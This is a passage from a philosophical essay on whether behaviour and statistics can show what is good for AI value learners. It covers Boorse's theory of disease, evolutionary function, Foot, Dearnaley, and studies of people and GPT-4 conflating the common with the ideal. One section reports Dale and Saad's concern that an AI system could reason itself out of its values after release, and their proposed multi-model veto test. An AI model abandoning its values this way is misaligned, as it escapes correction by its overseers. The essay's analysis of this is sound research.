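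This is a plausible account of how people get to know themselves, and it suggests that a learner could benefit from knowing what someone enjoyed as well as what she chose. But Wentworth and Lorell use "values" for something inside a person's mind, so their bridge leads from one psychological fact to another. A bully who tries humiliating people, enjoys it, and concludes on reflection that he values it may have learned something true about himself, but he hasn't learned that humiliating people is good.

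### The clinic that treats every disease

Boorse's theory avoids Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is", because calling someone "diseased" in Boorse's sense implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A doctor who recommends treatment adds the "ought" herself, usually by considering what the patient wants and what the disease will do to him.

An automated clinic that treated whatever Boorse's definition classifies as a disease would cure people of cowpox in the middle of a smallpox epidemic. It would also try to change the sexual orientation of gay patients, since Boorse's theory counts homosexuality as a disease. Boorse's definition would be no more evaluative for being used this way. The harm would come from the instruction to treat, and the fact that "diseased" implies no "ought" would not excuse the clinic.

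A value learner that acts on its conclusions resembles the clinic. While it only estimates rewards, its designers can use Boorse's defence. Under certain assumptions, a reward difference of 0.49 summarises what 100 people chose, and it implies nothing about what is good. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker likewise see no fallacy in using Moral Machine data as a summary of cultural preferences, but they expect the designers of a "moral machine" to care whether it is moral. Once a system chooses whatever earns the most reward, that defence is no longer enough. The system need not hold any view about what is good, but the people who set it to pursue that reward need a reason for doing so, and facts about behaviour alone can't provide one.

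A developer might answer that her product merely gives people what they want, as a taxi driver takes passengers where they ask to go. This is a reasonable answer for many products, but it is a normative one, because it assumes that serving people's wants is worthwhile or at least permissible. The comparison also makes the product look better than it is, because a taxi passenger names the destination and can change her mind on the way, whereas a value learner may infer what she wants from her past behaviour and act without asking.

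How much the developer has to justify therefore depends on what the system does with its conclusions. It needs no view about what is good to forecast that 62 people in 100 will watch. If it shows the teacher that she has stayed up on 20 of the last 30 school nights, she still decides what to do, but if it starts the next episode or locks the television at eleven, it has made the decision for her. A system that asks her first still relies on the normative premise that her answer should count, but that is much easier to defend than the premise that her habits should count.

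## Can natural function supply a standard that is not statistical?

Suppose every man's heart pumped as weakly as that of Mr Smith, the patient with heart failure. Boorse's definition would then count all these hearts as healthy, unless something in the environment had caused the damage. Many philosophers of biology would say they were all failing, because they define a part's function by its history, so how most hearts work today can't change what hearts are for.

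### What hearts were favoured for

On the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited similar hearts, so the heart's function is to pump. Hearts also make noise, but that is not their function because selection did not favour them for it.

This also explains why the trait exists. Garson, who defends a version of the theory, gives the example of zebras' stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. This effect can explain why zebras have stripes because earlier zebras' stripes kept flies away, and those zebras outbred zebras without stripes.

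Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) calls such an effect a "proper function". Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. It need not be able to do F itself. A defective can opener may never open a can, and a diseased heart may be unable to pump, but both still have those functions. Millikan argues that theories based only on what a thing can do now cannot handle such cases adequately.

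Buller quotes a similar definition that Karen Neander gave in 1991. On her definition, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that added to their owners' inclusive fitness and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Because inclusive fitness also counts copies of an animal's genes in its relatives, the prairie dog's warning call has a function even though it endangers the caller.

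The theory can account for the universal diseases that troubled Boorse. If soot has irritated everyone's lungs, all those lungs are dysfunctional, because they take up less oxygen than lungs were selected to take up. A harmful mutation that spread by chance to the whole species would also cause dysfunction on this theory, though Boorse's clause about environmental damage doesn't cover it.

It is less clear how much oxygen is enough. Schwartz observed in 2007 that neither selected-effects theorists nor their rivals had concentrated on where to draw the line between normal and abnormal. Even if the standard were how well our ancestors' lungs worked while selection was favouring them, someone would still have to choose a cut-off, because those lungs varied too. That choice would rely on statistics about ancestors instead of living people.

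A trait can also lose its function. Some fish in dark caves are blind, although their distant ancestors could see, and it would be odd to say that they all have an eye disease. Selected-effects theorists usually count only recent selection, so an eye no longer has the function of seeing if selection stopped maintaining sight long ago. The theory therefore allows a whole species to share a defect, but not indefinitely. Atherosclerosis is also awkward for the theory because it mostly kills people late in life, when selection has little effect, so it is hard to say how well selection ever required a 70-year-old's arteries to work.

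### When history is missing or misleading

Millikan considers an exact double of you formed by a chance collision of molecules. Its heart would pump as well as yours, but on her definition it would have no function, because it isn't a copy of anything. Many people find this absurd. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. She is proposing a theory of what functions are, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, not a description of what people have in mind when they use the word. That also answers critics such as Boorse, who objected that people understood the heart's function long before anyone knew about natural selection. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, thinks Millikan was wrong to rest the theory on a rejection of conceptual analysis.

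Such a double is unlikely, but many ordinary choices also lack the right history. Television is too recent for natural selection to have shaped decisions about when to stop watching it. Garson extends the theory to selection within a lifetime. A baby may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quiet one, and so keep crying that way. On Garson's view, the cry then acquires the function of attracting the father.

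This extension could give the teacher's viewing habits functions, but we couldn't use it to determine which of them are good for her. If she keeps watching because earlier episodes were exciting, the habit's function is presumably to provide excitement. A gambler's habit would likewise have the function of providing the thrill that reinforced it, so even a compulsion could function perfectly by this standard.

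A change of environment causes a different problem. A zebra's stripes can't deter flies in a zoo that has none, yet nothing is wrong with the zebra. We can allow for this by judging a trait by how it performs in conditions like those in which selection favoured it. But a taste for sugar and fat probably helped our ancestors through lean times, and it can lead to diabetes where food is cheap and plentiful. The appetite is still doing what selection favoured it for. If a value learner counted a choice as a mistake only when an evolved mechanism had malfunctioned, it would class much overeating as sound judgment.

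Selection can also favour traits that harm people. Garson mentions the possibility that the function of male jealousy is to make men wary of being cuckolded. If so, a man who follows his wife around may have a jealousy mechanism that works very well. A selected trait does not have to be common. Among ruffs, a kind of wading bird, about 1 percent of males look like females, and their unusual features have functions. Some evolutionary theorists conjecture that psychopathy, or the lack of empathy that goes with it, is a human trait of this kind, which is advantageous only while it is rare. If they are right, a psychopath's indifference to other people's suffering would not be a dysfunction.

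These conjectures are difficult to test. Our ancestors lived in fairly small populations, where chance strongly influences which genes spread, so a trait may be common even if selection never favoured it. Even if we knew a trait's complete history, we still wouldn't know whether the trait is good. Garson calls functions "normative" only in the sense that a trait can fail to perform its function, which doesn't imply that anyone should want it to succeed.

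### Dysfunction that does harm

Jerome Wakefield, a professor at New York University, argues in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014) that a person has a medical disorder only if some part of them fails to perform its biological function and the failure harms them. He treats dysfunction as a matter of fact and harm as a matter of value. He and Boorse disagree about what functions are, but both say a disorder requires a dysfunction, partly to prevent doctors from calling people ill merely because society dislikes how they behave. Boorse grants that Wakefield's theory offers virtually all the protection against this that his own does.

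Boorse thinks that a dysfunction is enough for disorder, and Wakefield offers counterexamples. Some people carry an infection without becoming ill. Others have situs inversus totalis, in which the internal organs mirror the usual layout. Wakefield argues that medicine recognises a dysfunction in such cases but no disorder, because the person is not harmed. He accuses Boorse of sliding from "this part is diseased" to "this person is diseased".

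Boorse replied in 2024 that medicine draws no such distinction. If there is a disease in your lung, you have a lung disease and are not perfectly healthy. About one person in ten has a fungal infection of the foot, often without knowing it, and dermatology textbooks use the same name for the infection whether or not it causes symptoms. Boorse argues that the mirror-image organs in Wakefield's first case work normally, so they involve no dysfunction. He says that Typhoid Mary, a cook who infected other people while feeling well, did have a disorder, and so do people with latent tuberculosis.

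Boorse has the stronger case on medical usage. But the disagreement matters less when someone has to decide what to do, because Boorse also expects people to consider harm then. He says anyone can add "evaluative criteria, to taste" to his concept and define harmful disease, treatable disease or disease that insurance should cover. Wakefield's definition makes the value judgment harder to overlook. A clinic that treated only harmful dysfunctions would probably leave cowpox untreated during a smallpox epidemic, because cowpox protects against smallpox.

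Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. When American psychiatry stopped listing homosexuality as a disorder, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer defended the decision by arguing that homosexuality need not be harmful, whether or not it involved a dysfunction. Wakefield defends the coherence of this argument and refers to "evolving social values". But values can change back, and in a society that persecuted gay people, a careless judge of harm might blame their orientation for the harm the persecution caused. Boorse thinks that if a definition with a harm clause fits psychiatry but not the rest of medicine, we should doubt whether psychiatry is a medical specialty. Veit (2025), in *Health and Disease Concepts Cannot Be Grounded in Social Justice Alone*, reports that more and more philosophers defend hybrid accounts, but that there has been hardly any progress towards a consensus.

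A value learner could adopt a similar two-part test. Before it treated the teacher's late night as a mistake, it would need evidence that something had interfered with her choice (perhaps she was half asleep when the next episode started) and that the result was bad for her. Facts about the evening might establish the interference, but whether the result was bad for her is a value judgment, which she could make herself. Under this test, a company also couldn't class a habit as a bias just because it found the habit inconvenient.

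### Wolves hunt in packs

Philippa Foot's book *Natural Goodness* (2001) looks for a standard in how a species lives, without relying on its evolutionary past. She draws on the philosopher Michael Thompson, who studied sentences such as "wolves hunt in packs", which doesn't mean that all wolves do, or even most. Thompson points out that "mayflies breed shortly before dying" is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed. Elizabeth Anscombe had earlier made the same point about teeth. The number of teeth that humans have as a species is higher than the average number per person.

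Together, sentences of this kind describe how members of a species get food, protect themselves and raise young, and Foot assesses individuals against that description. A wolf that eats its share of the kill without joining the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. If half the wolves in a forest became free riders, those wolves would all be defective in the same way.

Foot thinks moral judgments about people have the same structure. People depend on one another's promises, so someone who breaks a promise whenever it benefits them has a defect comparable to the free-riding wolf's. But she doesn't reduce human good to survival and reproduction. She thinks an inability to have children is a defect, but that a person who decides not to have any may be choosing well.

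Critics object that what a species does by nature may be cruel. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to breed again sooner. "Male lions kill their rivals' cubs" seems to belong in an account of how lions live as much as the sentence about wolves belongs in theirs. A male that spared the cubs would then be a defective lion. We may not mind that result for lions, but people have long raided their neighbours. If raids helped human groups survive, a man who refused to join one might count as a defective human being.

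Defenders of natural goodness reply that human beings act for reasons. John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It could ask why it should hunt with the others, and "because wolves do" would no longer be a sufficient answer. An account of human life has to include this ability to question what people usually do, and a man who refuses to raid because it is cruel may be using the ability well. Thompson adds that we know our own form of life partly by living it, and don't have to study ourselves as a naturalist studies wolves.

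This is a good reply, but it relies on a view about which reasons are good. A naturalist who recorded every raid and every refusal could not tell from the record which men had reasoned well. Foot's standard isn't based on frequency, so it avoids Boorse's trouble with universal defects. But to apply the standard to human conduct, a value learner would already have to know something about good reasons.

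### Evolved values as a target

Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher, makes a more direct proposal for AI in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. He suggests telling AI systems that "human values" are whatever evolved adaptations humans have about which outcomes they prefer. These include a liking for flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F. They also include wanting all the money in every bank in town, and the evolved sense of fairness that helps people live in groups where they can't have all that money.

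Dearnaley offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Dearnaley finds CEV loosely defined, and doubts that anyone can be sure it would arrive at a single answer. Evolutionary psychology at least studies something that exists. It might also explain people's errors, because human values took shape among hunter-gatherers in Africa and may misfire in very different surroundings. He concedes that much of the field currently consists of plausible hypotheses that are hard to test. His proposal defines what AI systems should investigate and leaves most of the investigation to them.

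He doesn't expect the result to rank every outcome. Killing all humans is wrong according to evolved moral intuitions, but those intuitions don't determine exactly how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion. They supply only a partial ordering. One reward function could assign −1,000 to human extinction, 1 to watching another episode and 0 to going to bed, while a second swapped the last two numbers. Both would fit the ordering, so it wouldn't settle whether the teacher should keep watching or go to bed.

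Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* also places values inside people, but proposes that they are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its estimate of how rewarding things will be. This definition leaves more room for values that a person acquires through experience and that none of her ancestors had.

A commenter on Dearnaley's post objects that evolved motives include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, so a system that copied them would be neither good nor safe. Dearnaley distinguishes serving people's values from giving an AI system the same drives, and he wants systems that care about human survival and not their own. This answers only part of the objection, because a system could still serve its users' wish to dominate their neighbours.

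On tribalism, Dearnaley replies that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. The commenter points out that technologically advanced tribes are fighting each other now. Dearnaley's advice is sensible, but it comes from thinking about the consequences of war rather than from his definition of human values, which includes hostility to outsiders if that hostility is an adaptation. He cannot simply exclude it as maladaptive today, because a group that wins a war may gain land and leave more descendants.

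Dearnaley illustrates the general difficulty with the taste for sugar. He expects AI systems to ask whether they should respect the appetite people have or the one that would suit modern life, and says that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". For serious mismatches he returns to something like CEV, in which the AI systems discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more. He adds that the habit of reflecting on our instincts and overriding them is itself an adaptation.

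That may be true, but then people decide by reflection which adaptations to keep, and the evolutionary origin of reflection does not show that they decide well. Evolutionary success would be a poor substitute for reflection. Contraception reduces the number of children people have, yet few of its users would call it a mistake for that reason.

In the discussion below the post, Dearnaley leaves open the case where 96 to 98 percent of people share a set of inherited values and the other 2 to 4 percent have different genes and different values. He explains that his definition covers what the great majority have in common. Applied literally, the definition excludes the minority's values because they are rare, which makes the standard statistical again, though based on shared genes rather than shared behaviour.

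A selected-effects theorist needn't exclude a trait for being rare, as the ruffs show. The minority's dispositions might resemble a rare blood group, which is one of several normal types. But if the conjecture about psychopathy is right, the same rule would also count indifference to other people's suffering as normal. Most of us would want to protect a harmless minority taste and restrain a dangerous one because of their effects on people, even if both had the same kind of evolutionary history.

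### Should we trust values that evolved?

Dearnaley treats the evolutionary origin of our values as a reason to use them as a target, but other philosophers treat it as a reason to doubt them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this doubt with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not that was good.

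Street presents the argument as a dilemma for people who think that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes. If natural selection had no connection with truths about what is valuable, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to have led us to them. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, which Street considers a bad scientific hypothesis. She concludes that value depends on our attitudes. On her view, a different evolutionary history could have made different things valuable.

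Dearnaley sets aside the question of moral truth, so he can accept all this without changing his definition. But Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments still matter to a system that aims at what people want. People may want it to consider the best evidence about where their values came from. For example, a man who learns that his distrust of foreigners evolved to help small bands compete may no longer want an AI system to act on it. Debunking arguments against particular values, such as retribution or favouring our own species, are more plausible than an argument against all values at once, which would leave us with no values for choosing a better set.

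Dale and Saad also worry that a system could start with suitable values and then argue itself out of them. IRL would not prevent this. After release, a learner that had correctly inferred what people value might read a debunking argument and change its goals. In principle it could also learn from people how to respond to such arguments, but experts disagree about them and there is no uncontroversial set of examples to learn from. Dale and Saad would prefer systems to change their values too little rather than too much, because human overseers can correct too little change later, while a powerful system that wrongly abandons its values may cause a catastrophe.

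They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a simple test, researchers would give three language models fabricated evidence that moral truth has nothing to do with the human belief that premature death is bad. The models would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. If the killing requires a unanimous vote, the parliament passes the test as long as one model refuses.

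The members would have to differ in more than their instructions, because three copies of one model with different instructions might all accept the same bad argument, just as a large majority can share a bias. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' training data and design as well. They acknowledge that the scheme suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which excludes highway driving.

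## Why do people and language models treat the normal as good?

Psychologists have found that people often decide what is good at least partly by noticing what is common, and that they mix the two in a similar way when they use the word "normal". A designer who doubts that statistics or evolution can show what is good may therefore not get further evidence by asking people to rate behaviour.

### From a carpenter's square to the average man

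"Normal" comes from the Latin *norma*, a carpenter's square. The Romans also used *norma* for a rule or pattern. Whether a corner is square is a matter of geometry, and builders care about it because leaning walls tend to fall. Boorse recounts the word's history, drawing largely on *The Taming of Chance* by the philosopher Ian Hacking.

The modern sense of "normal" took hold in medicine. In 1828 the French physician F.-J.-V. Broussais argued that a diseased organ is one whose normal excitation has become excessive, so illness differs from health only in degree. Astronomers knew that repeated measurements of one thing scatter around the true value in a bell-shaped curve. Soon after Broussais, the astronomer Adolphe Quetelet applied this curve to differences between people, such as their heights, and treated the average of a population as something real, the "average man". The philosopher Elliott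 Sober thinks Quetelet also carried over the idea of error. On that reading, an unusually tall man is a mistake, like an inaccurate sighting of a star.

Auguste Comte extended Broussais's idea from bodies to whole societies. In Hacking's account, the normal then changed from the ordinary healthy state to a purified one for people to strive towards. Francis Galton, by contrast, thought the average was mediocre, and as a founder of eugenics he wanted to improve on it. He regarded human variation as real rather than as error, and in 1889 he called the bell curve "normal" because he thought it was found everywhere in nature.

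Hacking concludes that the word "normal" has long connected facts with values by suggesting that "what is normal is also all right". In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe quote the statistician Karl Pearson's 1920 complaint that the name "normal curve" leads people to think every other distribution is somehow abnormal.

Cowles and Knobe argue that the value-free average needs explaining more than the value-laden "normal" does. If four people watch television for 4, 0.5, 2.5 and 7 hours, a scientist calculates the average, 3.5, and describes each person as above or below it, without asking how much television is good for anyone. Scientists in 1800 commonly used concepts that mixed facts and values, as ordinary people still do. Cowles and Knobe list several possible causes of scientists' shift to value-free concepts, including politicians' growing trust in numbers and the spread of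 calculating machines, but don't settle on one. If they are right, Boorse's attempt to define health by statistics alone goes against a very common habit of thought, which may be one reason so many readers suspect him of relying on hidden value judgements.

### Does "normal" mean more than "typical"?

Boorse thinks Hacking has mistaken what people convey with the word "normal" for what it means. He argues that, outside technical uses, it always means typical, at least typical or at most typical. A politician who promises to return crime to normal levels isn't promising to prevent a record low, so "normal" here means "at most typical". A doctor who tells parents that their child will have normal intelligence means "at least typical".

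When calling something normal implies approval, the approval comes from what the speaker and listener already value. "Temperatures are abnormally high" means the same thing in Miami in August as in northern Minnesota in January, but it is bad news in Miami and good news in Minnesota. Going back to normal life after a Caribbean cruise can be depressing. Boorse compares this to how coin collectors hear "common". They consider common coins worthless, so when they hear that a coin is common, they immediately conclude that it is worthless, although the word doesn't mean that.

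Boorse is making a claim about language, and it does not resolve Hacking's practical worry. He accepts that people often express approval by calling something normal. In an endnote, he adds that if he is wrong about the meaning, he would say that "normal" sometimes means "good [or acceptable] because typical".

### How much television is normal?

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested how people use the word. They recruited 92 people online and asked about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amounts, a third gave the ideal amounts and a third gave the normal amounts. Some of the mean answers were:

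| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, whereas chance alone would put it there for about a third of them. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. The six exceptions included the late doctor, and three of the six turned up again when they repeated the study with more people. They conclude that "normal" isn't simply a weighted mixture of average and ideal, and that some other factor must play a part.

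A purely statistical explanation might account for the television figure, but it doesn't fit the exercise figure. "Normal" might just mean what most people do, and most people watch less television than the average because a few very heavy viewers raise it. Some people also exercise far more than others, so the same explanation would put the normal amount of exercise below the average, but it came out above.

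Boorse's account could explain both figures. If participants took "a normal amount" of television to mean "at most a typical amount", three hours would qualify as well as four. If they took a normal amount of exercise to mean "at least a typical amount", nearly seven hours would qualify too. The wording may also have influenced participants. When the question was about the average, they were asked how much television a person watches, but in the other two questions they were asked what amount was normal or ideal "for a person to watch", which sounds more like a request for advice.

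Another of Bear and Knobe's experiments is harder for him to explain. They invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed people 100 pictures of stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. The computer picked the best length at random for each participant, so it could be common or rare. Participants then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal stagnar. Both the average length and the best length affected their answers, and 47 percent of the answers lay between the two, compared with the third expected by chance. A control group made an average stagnar instead, and their answers moved slightly away from the best length, so the others had not simply misremembered the average.

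The answers varied a great deal, and the average and the ideal together explained only about 15 percent of the variation. Still, the tool was imaginary, so participants didn't need advice about it. Boorse might say that a normal tool works at least as well as is typical. His fallback fits less well, because a length that earned an A could be rare, and participants could hardly have thought it was good because it was typical.

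Bear and Knobe also found the pattern when they left out the word "normal". They described six grandmothers and asked some people how average each was, others how ideal, and others how good an example of a grandmother. People thought the most average was a 70-year-old who bakes, reads and loves her grandchildren, but sometimes gets grumpy and wants to be alone. They thought a sweeter one, who tells stories and knits, was less average but a better example. The same happened with dogs, salads, hospitals and cars. Since people mix the average and the ideal even without the word "normal", Boorse could attribute the mixture to a general habit rather than to the word's meaning.

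The bullying figure supports Boorse more directly. Participants put the normal rate at about 27 percent, about the same as the average, although their ideal was about 2 percent, so they could call something normal without approving of it. On this evidence, Boorse is right that "normal" need not express approval, but probably wrong that people's values never affect what they count as normal. That error need not undermine his theory of disease, because he could replace "normal" with "typical" throughout. But patients who are told that something is normal may still take more reassurance from the word than the statistics justify.

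### Is it all right if everyone does it?

Other experiments test whether people approve of something more when they learn that it is common. These experiments are relevant to the other half of Boorse's account, the background assumption that what is typical is acceptable, though they don't test what "normal" means.

*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common generous and selfish choices were. Participants watched people play a game in which each player could keep a sum of money or invest it for the benefit of the whole group, and they judged the choices after every round. When most players kept their money, participants judged keeping it more moral and less deserving of punishment than when few did. They also judged generosity more moral when it was common. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour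 is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), they still rated generosity above selfishness.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured how individuals change their minds in six studies with 2,671 people. In five of the studies, participants rated a set of behaviours, answered trivia questions as a distraction, and then rated the same behaviours again after learning that either 20 or 80 percent of the people in the scene were doing them. The 80 percent figure raised the ratings, and the 20 percent figure lowered them by a smaller amount.

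Frequency affected ratings more for conventions, such as talking in a library, and fairness, such as cheating in a test, than for harm, such as stealing a colleague's lunch, or personal preferences, such as wearing socks with sandals. It also changed participants' views of what other people consider moral more than their own views of what is moral. So a designer who wants ratings that depend less on frequency should ask "Do you think this is right?" instead of "Would people approve?", and can probably rely more on answers about theft than on answers about library manners. All the participants came from one online marketplace, so the results may not hold in other societies.

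Surveys suggest that the association between the common and the moral is widespread. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses data from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable acts are, such as cheating on taxes. The two ratings tended to rise together. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people think 150 everyday behaviours are, each in a particular setting. Such a correlation could arise because people approve of what is common or because they do what they approve of. In experiments by Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas, participants inferred that common behaviour was moral and that moral behaviour was common. They also confused the two ideas when recalling what they had read.

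Children readily infer what is good from what is typical. In a study described in the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, Steven Roberts and colleagues told participants about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and then showed them, for example, a Hibble playing with the toys that Glerks usually play with. Children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad to differ from one's group in this way, though older children disapproved less. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports a similar result for music, in which children explained their disapproval with phrases such as "that's not allowed".

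The adults in Roberts's study didn't share the children's disapproval. This seems to conflict with the experiments on adults, but choosing a toy is close to a personal preference, and Deutchman and colleagues found only small changes for preferences. Perhaps adults have learned which kinds of difference don't matter, while young children disapprove of any difference.

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) suggest that people treat the normal as good because of how they explain it. When people wonder why roses are the usual gift on Valentine's Day, they first think of how beautiful roses are. The main reason, according to Tworek and Cimpian, is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk in February. If people think roses are the usual gift because of what roses are like, the custom seems natural and even necessary, and they can easily conclude that people ought to give roses, which the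 commercial explanation doesn't encourage.

To test this, Tworek and Cimpian gave 122 adults neutral reports about common American habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and asked whether things should be that way. People who more strongly favoured explanations based on the nature of things were also more likely to say yes (a correlation of 0.30). Education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world did not account for the link. This correlation leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. But Tworek and Cimpian also changed the explanations experimentally, with adults and children, and conclude from all five studies that the bias towards such explanations helps cause people to infer that what is typical is good.

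Commonness has less influence on whom people punish. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Participants mainly punished partners who betrayed their cooperation, whether betrayal was common or rare. They punished it more when most partners cooperated, which agrees with Lindström and colleagues' results. But they were much less inclined to punish someone for cooperating when most partners chose betrayal. So people don't treat every departure from the majority as wrong. When they already have a clear view of what is wrong, learning what is common changes how severely they judge it.

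### The first number from GPT-4

A language model writes by choosing each next word, or part of a word, according to probabilities it learned from a vast amount of text, so one might expect its offhand answers to reflect what is common. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring Value Biases*, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4. In separate conversations, they asked the model for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. They asked each question ten times for each of 40 topics, many of them from Bear and Knobe's list, and got usable answers for 36 topics.

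For 24 of the 36 topics, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. For example, with its randomness set to zero, GPT-4 put average television viewing at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2, and its first number was 2.5. Bear and Knobe's participants also put the normal amount between the average and the ideal, though they were answering a different question.

This is weak evidence for a general bias. If the first number were equally likely to fall on either side of the average, 24 or more of the 36 would land on the ideal side about 3 percent of the time. But GPT-4's first numbers averaged 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day and 3.2 for the hours a person sleeps in a night, so it may often have given a small number regardless of the topic. For 30 of the 36 topics, its ideal was below its average, so a small number would often land on the ideal side by accident. Of the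 six topics with a higher ideal, only two had a first number above the average.

The researchers' second experiment largely avoids this problem. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. In one version, the prompt said that doctors recommend as much glubbing as possible, and longer hours had better grades. In a second version, shorter hours had better grades, and in a third there were no grades. When asked for the average, GPT-4 was close to the true average in every version. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers that shifted significantly towards the hours with better grades. The recommendation to glub was so strong that the model may have taken a high number to be the answer the researchers wanted. Even so, its answers moved from the typical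 value towards the good one, although it could report the average correctly.

Sivaprasad and colleagues point out that nothing in next-word prediction obviously favours good outcomes. GPT-4 might have picked up the tendency from human writing, which mixes what is common with what is desirable, or from later training on people's ratings. These experiments can't separate the two. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may behave differently.

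People in the moral experiments judged what is good partly by what is common, whereas GPT-4's ideals affected the examples it gave. Either effect could mislead a value learner. If a designer used a language model to simulate the 100 viewers instead of observing them, the simulated viewers might go to bed earlier than real ones. The answers would also reflect the model's own ideals, and Sivaprasad and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-4's values and people's for the topics they tested. GPT-4's ideal number of lies a week was zero, while Bear and Knobe's participants thought the ideal was nearly three.

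### When ratings follow the crowd

Suppose a designer asks 100 raters whether it is better to watch another episode at eleven o'clock or go to bed. If they know nothing about what other people do, 40 choose watching, and the formula that turns ratings into rewards gives watching a reward 0.41 lower than going to bed. Now suppose the raters first learn that 62 percent of people watch, and that this adds 0.6 to the appeal of watching for each of them. About 55 now choose watching, so the formula gives it a reward 0.19 higher than going to bed, although the raters have learned nothing new about sleep or television.

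Autoplay may account for some of the 62 percent, so a setting Netflix chose can end up in the ratings as a judgment about how to spend an evening. The 0.6 is invented, and the real effect is probably smaller for a personal matter like this than for a question of fairness. But the example shows why ratings can't serve as an independent check on behaviour if the raters have taken that behaviour into account.

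A learner will be too confident if it treats people's behaviour and their ratings as independent evidence when the raters merely approve of whatever most people do. If it takes each as favouring watching by 2 to 1, it will conclude that together they favour watching by 4 to 1. But such ratings add nothing to the evidence from behaviour, so the odds should stay at 2 to 1, however many raters there are.

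Raters may have good reason to consider what is common. If most people in a village avoid a certain mushroom, a newcomer would be wise to avoid it too. But if the newcomer then reports that the mushroom is bad because the villagers avoid it, a learner that has already seen what the villagers eat shouldn't count the report as new evidence.

Chatbot raters usually compare two answers without any figures on how common each one is. They may still recognise familiar phrasing and opinions, and if they prefer these, training can strengthen the preference. Developers normally penalise a chatbot for moving far from the probabilities it started with. Under the standard penalty, the chatbot does best by giving each answer a probability proportional to p × exp(r/λ), where p is the answer's starting probability, r is its learned reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If raters' preference for familiar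 answers adds α ln p to the reward, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the new probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/λ. Suppose two such answers start at 60 and 40 percent. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the power is 3, so the more common answer rises to 77 percent and the other falls to 23 percent, even though they are equally good.

Approving of whatever is common can also keep a bad practice going. Lindström and colleagues simulated populations whose members judge common behaviour to be more moral, and found that this alone could produce norms that stay stable for a long time and then suddenly change. In a small model of this effect, everyone chooses by the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, and the appeal of a practice is its real advantage plus a bonus for commonness. The bonus rises steadily from −3 when nobody follows the practice to +3 when everybody does. If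 the practice is worse than the alternative by 0.4 and nearly everyone follows it at the start, the share following it settles at about 82 percent. If the disadvantage grows to 0.5, the share falls to about 4 percent.

A learner that observed the first population would infer that the practice is better by 1.55. If it then asked people to rate the practice and they gave it the same bonus, their ratings would reinforce the error. A recommender system that then promoted the practice would make it even more common, which would raise its ratings further.

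Designers could try to measure the bonus and remove it. Following Deutchman and colleagues' method, they could tell different raters that 20 or 80 percent of people do something and see how much the ratings change. To correct the ratings, they would have to decide how much of the change is a mistake and how much is a reasonable response to evidence, as with the mushroom. They would also miss the effect of whatever raters believed about the behaviour before the test, including what they had learned from years of seeing other people act, because the test varies only the stated percentage. Deutchman and colleagues used familiar behaviours and note that participants probably already had opinions about them.

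## What must be added to behaviour before it can show what is good?

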